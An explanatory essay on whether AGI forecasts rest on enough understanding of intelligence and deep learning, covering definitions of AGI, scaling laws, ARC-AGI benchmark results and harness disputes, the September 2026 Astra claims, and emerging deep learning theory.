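# Do we understand intelligence, emergence and deep learning well enough to forecast artificial general intelligence with confidence?

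## What does it mean to say that AGI forecasts lack a foundation?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, while other researchers hold that current methods cannot produce general intelligence at all. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) records both positions. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term had shifted considerably by then, and that systems from several years ago already met some of the older definitions.

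To say that AGI forecasts lack a foundation is to say that the reasons behind them are too weak to support them, however expert the forecaster. One objection to nearly all of these forecasts is that nobody understands intelligence or deep learning well enough to make them. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that takes GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) as a leading example of the technology, makes this case by contrasting deep learning with physics. Physicists have a precise mathematical framework for electrons and quarks, and a model of the cosmos. The engineers who build deep learning systems use heuristics and try many designs to see which work. According to the essay, when these engineers forecast AGI, they may be judging mostly from the speed of recent progress, much as a lay person would.

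### Networks, loss, compute and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of simple units called neurons, which were loosely inspired by brain cells. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results, applies a simple transformation to the sum and passes on the resulting number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network that processes images, in which the first layers might pick out edges and the deeper layers faces. These features arise without a programmer specifying them, as training adjusts the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come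 next.

Training usually starts from random weights. The model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training program computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing, a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The average of these penalties over a great many tokens is the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in one line:

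θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Developers call the first and longest round of training "pre-training". Afterwards they train the model further on selected examples, or reward it for good answers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Leading models use far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also found that, since early 2025, a growing share of the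 gains has come from later rounds of training and from extra compute when the model is used.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people care about, because the tasks include law questions, chemistry problems and programming. But these tasks still differ from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems that score at or above expert level on a test are often less useful in practice than their scores suggest, because the test leaves out much of the messiness of real tasks.

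### The basic scaling law

The best-known regularity in deep learning connects compute with loss. In its basic form it reads:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute cannot remove because text is not wholly predictable. After the words "she opened the", for example, several continuations are possible, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The second term, A·C^(-a), is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The positive constant A sets the size of this term and depends on the units used to measure compute, while the exponent a sets how fast the term shrinks as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) use information theory to interpret E as an estimate of the randomness in the data, and the reducible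 loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Suppose that a = 0.05 and a developer uses ten times the compute. The reducible part of the loss becomes A·(10C)^(-0.05), which is 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, times its old value. So a model with a loss of 2.5, 1.5 of which is irreducible, would improve to about 2.39. Using a hundred times the compute would leave about 0.79 of the reducible part, and halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times.

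The figure of 0.05 is only illustrative. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of about 0.054 for language, and Henighan and colleagues found 0.048, but both used formulas without a floor. Henighan and colleagues could not include one for language because even the largest models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate of it. They did include a floor for images, video and mathematics problems, and the exponents there were between 0.1 and 0.19. At 0.15, ten times the compute would leave about 0.71 of the reducible part, a much larger reduction than at 0.05.

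Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, and extrapolating means extending that line. Only experiments can show how far it holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, classes the law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Kaplan and colleagues found that, far beyond the sizes they had tested, their formula for loss against compute contradicts their formula for loss against data, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point. Why loss follows such a curve is still unknown. The formula gives only an average error at predicting text, so a forecaster still has to get from that error to abilities, and from abilities to AGI, a system that can do the full range of intellectual work.

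### What makes a forecast confident

An AGI forecast assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates and to AGI never arriving. It is confident if most of the probability falls within a narrow span of years, or if it puts the chance of arrival by a given date near 0 or 1.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast for the AI researcher is confident in the sense just given, since it puts more than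 half the probability on a single year. The forecast for white-collar work meets that standard only toward the top of its range. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That window is narrow, but we can't tell how confident the forecast is without a probability.

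The AI experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a much wider spread in April and May 2026. The question used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these answers is crude, since they are medians of separate questions, but it gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with no single decade holding most of the probability.

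A forecast can be confident whether it predicts that AGI will come early or late. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2100 is as confident as someone who gives it a 99% chance by 2030. But not every sceptic is confident. One sceptic, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum essay, put the chance of AGI within 50 years below one half when pressed for a number, and called the justification for even that estimate very weak.

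Those who say that AGI forecasts lack a foundation are objecting to uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than randomness. In a May 2026 brief on AI risk, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) imagines someone who must predict the roll of a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of a star could be anything from one in six, if the hidden faces are all blank, to four in six, if they all have stars. Seeing the hidden faces would remove the person's ignorance of the odds, but the roll would still be random.

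### What a forecast can rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a sceptic. They are writing about the risk of human extinction, but the same three apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Some forecasts can be derived from a theory. For example, astronomers can use the laws of motion and gravity, and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, to calculate the time and path of a solar eclipse decades ahead.

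A forecaster can also extend a pattern found in past data. A car insurer has no theory of any particular crash. It looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and assumes that next year will resemble the record. The estimate depends on which drivers it chooses for comparison, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it varies by something like 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Eclipses can be predicted from either a theory or a pattern. Babylonian astronomers had no theory of gravity and predicted them from a cycle of about 18 years.

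Forecasters turn to expert judgement when they have neither an explicit theory nor a known regularity to apply. In 2015, for example, people wanted to know whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had ever done. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, observed that this could be seen as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each kind of event has its own track record, and a forecaster has to weigh them without a formula. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, such judgement adds no independent support, because the expert still relies on some theory or regularity without having to state it. A good record on similar questions can make up for this, but only if such questions exist.

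Real forecasts often combine these. For example, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, scientists start with thousands of observed small impacts and use a physical model of how impact frequency falls with energy to extrapolate to large impacts, which nobody has observed.

AGI forecasts also combine theory, trends and judgement, with theory contributing the least. The expert panel based its dates on judgement. Lifland and colleagues extend several trends, including the recent pace of AI progress and the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work. They get dates from 2027 to mid-2028, then add their own judgement. The estimates that come closest to a derivation from theory assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far more tenuous than anything in asteroid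 modelling.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts compute trends and scaling laws among the inputs with predictive value. But it also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This suggests that forecasts depend heavily on the forecaster's own judgement as well as on the data.

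### The argument in three steps

The complaint can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A confident forecast of AGI needs a sound account of what intelligence is, when abilities appear and what deep learning cannot do.
2. No such account exists.
3. So confident forecasts of AGI, early or late, are unwarranted.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to reject one of them or dispute what "unwarranted" amounts to.

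Premise 1 requires three kinds of knowledge, each for a different reason. Without an account of intelligence, a forecaster cannot measure how far away AGI is. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* describes a scale on which the 1950s are at 0 and AGI is at 100, and expresses uncertainty about whether progress so far amounts to 5, 0.5 or 0.05. Forecasters also need an account of when abilities appear, because a smooth curve of falling loss gives no dates if abilities arrive in jumps. The limits of deep learning matter both to people who expect AGI soon and to those who expect a long wait, because a real barrier would stop present trends short of AGI, while the absence of one would remove a main reason for expecting a long wait.

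Premise 1 raises the question of whether a forecaster needs all this. Insurers and Babylonian astronomers predicted well without a theory. Is AGI enough like their cases that we could forecast it from a trend, or from the judgement of people with good forecasting records?

Premise 2 is a claim about how much of each account researchers already have. Simon and colleagues write that understanding of deep learning "remains primitive", though their paper's main thesis is that a theory is on its way. Understanding comes in degrees, and what researchers have now may or may not help them forecast when AGI will arrive. A theory could explain falling loss very well without helping to predict when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

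Step 3 raises the question of what to believe instead. The essay is aimed at people who expect AGI within about 50 years, but not knowing what deep learning cannot do is just as much a problem for someone who is sure that it will fail. Someone who gives up both kinds of certainty still has to decide how widely to spread the probability of AGI arriving, and around which years.

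## Is there a theory of intelligence that says what AGI is?

Researchers have several conflicting theories of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and finds that none is widely accepted. Chen judges them by a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed for the word "probability", which also lacked an agreed definition around 1950. Carnap held that a precise definition of a loose everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory for some use, but not right or wrong. To be useful to a forecaster, a definition of AGI must show what to measure and how far present systems are from the level that counts as AGI.

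### Universal intelligence

The most mathematical account starts from a plain idea. According to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, after each action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, an intelligent agent will notice the bias after some rounds and change its guess. Chess, a maze or an exam fits the same form, and the measure adds up an agent's results over every such environment:

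Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

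Legg and Hutter couldn't give infinitely many environments equal weight, so they gave simpler ones more. They chose simplicity to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

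The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess but little elsewhere, so its total score would be very low. A crude program that records which action has earned the highest reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

But nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. The calculation requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. Υ also depends on the programming language used. Legg and Hutter expect the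 effect to be small for any reasonable language, but a language that shortens one environment's description by 10 bits multiplies that environment's weight by about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

Even with an exact score, a forecaster couldn't tell how far a system is from AGI. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score, and the formula doesn't specify which score counts as human-level. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point."

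### A score built from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing human intelligence, the one kind of general intelligence that everybody accepts. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) build on that work and require an AGI to at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score a system on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived that theory by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test results that rise and fall together across people. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

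| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
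| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This is the closest thing to the scale that the Effective Altruism Forum essay imagined, with the 1950s at 0 and AGI at 100. The total rose by about 15 points a year between 2023 and 2025. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100 in about 2028, but the separate rows give good reason to distrust it. Both models scored 0 in long-term memory storage, where an AGI needs full marks, so that row has no upward trend to extend. Speed and memory retrieval didn't improve either.

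The total also depends on how one combines the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them, so strength in mathematics can make up for an inability to store memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the total with other kinds of average, on the grounds that a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually functions badly overall. Adding the scores puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives it 0. The theory of human abilities doesn't help much in choosing between these methods, because psychologists derived it from people, and very few people are excellent at calculus but unable to store new memories.

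Hendrycks and colleagues say their target is human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge AGI claims, finds another gap in the definition, which leaves open whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it should count as AGI.

### Levels of AGI and economic definitions

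In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which sets no single threshold for AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the framework separates depth, how well a system performs a task, from breadth, the range of tasks it can handle. A pocket calculator has superhuman depth but almost no breadth, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate.

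A forecaster who uses this framework has to choose a depth and a breadth before giving a date. In its question to its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute specified a professional standard for depth and a share of each occupation's tasks for breadth. The framework makes such choices explicit, which helps when two forecasts use the same label for different systems. It contains no estimate of how long AI will take to get from one level to the next.

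Economic definitions of AGI use tasks from the labour market. OpenAI's requires AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is closer than any cognitive test to what workers and governments want to know, but "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. A system that can do a job may also go unused for years if it costs too much or the law requires a person. Forecasting when AGI will show up in employment statistics therefore means forecasting prices, regulation and adoption as well as AI. Testing AI on professional tasks avoids the wait for adoption. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra, the model that set off the AGI claims of the month before.

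### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this account, being good at chess is little evidence of intelligence by itself, because a developer can produce that skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. If one player reaches a given standard after a hundred games and another after ten million, the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start out knowing more about similar games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI in a similar way in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A test for AGI should therefore compare how efficiently systems and humans learn unfamiliar tasks.

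ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% ARC Prize had set for its grand prize.

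ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for the people who finished that level. This is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

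R&D World reported that the best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

All these results come from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each new grid and passes on its moves. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward the notes that a model writes for itself but drops the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI complained in July that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every turn. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied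 that a common setup keeps the comparison fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It has since published results for both setups, and they differ widely:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result.

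Other developers had found the same effect earlier. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. By July the researchers had reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing the models' weights, though they reran the games that went badly and kept the better score. The best official score that month was 7.8%, on a less exposed set of games. A forecaster could have used July's results to place AI near the bottom of the scale or very near the top.

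Chollet's definition doesn't settle which reading is right, because it leaves open whether memory software is part of the learner. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings in its own products.

ARC Prize also misjudged how AI would fall short. Before the launch, it expected that AI would still need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

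The foundation had warned from the start that scoring near the maximum on the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which much of life lacks. If people can learn a game easily and an AI system can't, the system falls short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Success is much weaker evidence that a system meets the definition, because the games don't test any other skills. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

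### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interpreted this as a claim about history that people might accept in retrospect, not as a report that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. When a journalist asked whether it was a formal announcement, Brockman said that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). He was more direct in an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived."

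Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In one of the newer proposals, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

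Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had evidence on the imitation game only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed measures. The society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the company's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Overall, the society found that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

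People could not agree from test scores how much better GPT-6 Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, but both models scored 61 on the broader Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepted the ARC-AGI results that OpenAI was advertising and called them "great and impressive", but denied that they prove AGI. He and Brockman could agree on every score and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

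The researchers Musser interviewed are divided in a similar way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with language models. In his view, predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that does it well can take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, says today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would learn better from far less text. The two would still disagree if a model scored higher on an existing test, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of what a system can do and Bach is judging how efficiently it learns.

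虎嗅网 argues that the dispute shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the dispute. A system capable enough to satisfy every definition would do so, but one that satisfied only some of them would leave people arguing, as they are now.

The disagreement is also about what Astra can do. Marcus suspects that it will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and experience can show whether he is right. A good theory of intelligence would help us predict a system's untested abilities from its known scores. Psychologists can do this for people to some extent, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Astra gained a lot on ARC-AGI-3 and nothing on Artificial Analysis' index, which is a reason for caution about making the same inference for AI.

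### Can a checkable milestone replace a theory?

Many forecasters would say they don't need a theory of intelligence, only a milestone that everyone can check. A person can forecast when a runner will break a record without defining athletic ability. A person could also have forecast when a team would score 85% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles without any opinion about what intelligence is, and then checked the forecast against the results of the 2026 competition.

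This reply considerably weakens the first premise, that a confident forecast needs a sound account of what intelligence is. If two forecasters agree on a milestone, they can tell whether their forecasts disagree and later find out who was closer. Carnap found that people who argued over the word "probability" had two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and the remedy was to say which one they meant. Forecasters can likewise give separate dates for human-level cognition, human-level learning efficiency and the ability to do most jobs.

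Good milestones are hard to write. A forecast made in March 2026 of when a model would first score 95% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games would have needed to specify the setup. A model reached that score in September 2026 with the adapted setup, but none had done so with the standard one by early December. The easiest milestones to check also tend to be narrow. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using an openly available model and four graphics chips. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, with no single decisive component. Someone could have predicted that result perfectly and learned little about when AI will do the full range of intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is much broader, but a panel has to judge whether AI has reached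 it.

Defining a milestone also doesn't show how long it will take to reach. In March 2026, the requirements for scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3 were public, and the best model scored 0.5%. A forecaster could not work out from the test's definition whether the rest would take six months or twenty years. That required knowing something about how AI systems improve.

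## How much does the theory of deep learning explain?

Deep learning theory tries to explain how AI systems improve during training. The fullest account of its results is an April 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, who argue that a scientific theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because it would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. Several of the paper's 14 authors produced results that it covers, so it is advocacy as well as a survey.

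Their optimism starts from the fact that developers know the network's structure, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and can record every weight at every step. But billions of weights interact, so developers can't tell from the rule for one step where a million steps will lead.

### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues present five kinds of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which very large networks become simple, regularities found by measurement, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

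The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear transformation that an ordinary neuron applies. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by their product, u. Suppose that training should bring u to some target value s. If the weights start out equal, the loss is the squared error and the steps are very small, u changes at this rate:

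du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero, it barely grows, but then it climbs steeply and levels off at s. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that a larger linear network, given suitable data and starting weights, learns many patterns independently, each along its own S-shaped curve. The strongest patterns come first, and a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Someone who watched only the early part of a curve could easily conclude that the network was not learning that pattern.

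Theorists approximate large networks by studying networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to a real box of gas. They found that these networks train in two ways, depending on how strongly one scales down the output. In "lazy" training, the weights hardly move, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" training, the network's internal features change to suit the data. The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. In one experiment, a 200-neuron network learned to imitate a three-neuron network. With a large output multiplier, its weights stayed almost where they were while the loss fell. With a small one, they grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. Theorists can solve lazy training almost completely, but using it to model real networks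 often leads them to overestimate how much data those networks need, because real networks learn features.

The most surprising of the measured regularities involves sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness typically rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate (the step size), and then hovers there without making training diverge. They named this regime the edge of stability. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 15 halves the distance at each step, while a curvature of 25 increases it by half. Later work explained that sharpness stays near the threshold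 because bouncing across the valley pushes the weights toward flatter regions. Nobody can explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The theory is also most complete for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers train language models on a small batch at a time.

The evidence closest to engineering practice concerns the learning rate. Its best value normally falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one, and repeatedly tuning the largest models would cost too much. Analysis of infinitely wide networks led to μP, a way of rescaling the weights and updates that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across widths. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The method came from mathematics rather than a fitted curve, but it predicts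 only good training settings, not what the trained model will be able to do. The derivation also holds strictly only at infinite width and doesn't fully explain how well the method works in practice.

Simon and colleagues give examples of behaviour that different networks share. Image generators that work by removing random noise step by step produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise, even when their architectures are quite different. Language and vision models also appear to represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, though recent work cited in the paper found that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If such shared behaviour is widespread, a theory tested on one network should carry over to others.

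### Three explanations of the scaling law

Scaling laws are also measured regularities, and they are the ones that matter most to forecasters. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. Researchers have proposed many explanations, but several quite different mechanisms produce a power law, so the shape of the curve does little to distinguish between them. A better test is whether an explanation gives the right exponent.

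One candidate is the dimension of the data. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. The number of these ways is the dimension, d. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a network with N parameters divides the space of possible inputs into about N small regions and approximates the right answer within each by a simple linear function. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them. The error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so the loss falls as the fourth power of the width. Putting these together gives

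L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d)

The more ways the data can vary (its dimension), the more slowly loss falls as models grow. This prediction held up well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate artificial "teacher" networks with a known number of inputs, but less well for language. The exponent for GPT-type models was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 inside the models. The measurement doesn't refute their argument, which strictly gives only a minimum for the exponent, and a dimension of 90 puts that minimum at 0.044. But it does make the formula a poor forecasting tool, because ten times the parameters would leave 90% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.044, compared with 84% at 0.076.

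Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numbered list, starting with the most frequently useful. If the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the skills still missing after the first n account for a loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large holds twice as many skills, and the exponent for parameters is α. Rare skills turn up in few examples, so if the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is slightly smaller.

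Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some more frequent than others, to show that the mechanism can work. For each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, at its own scale, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

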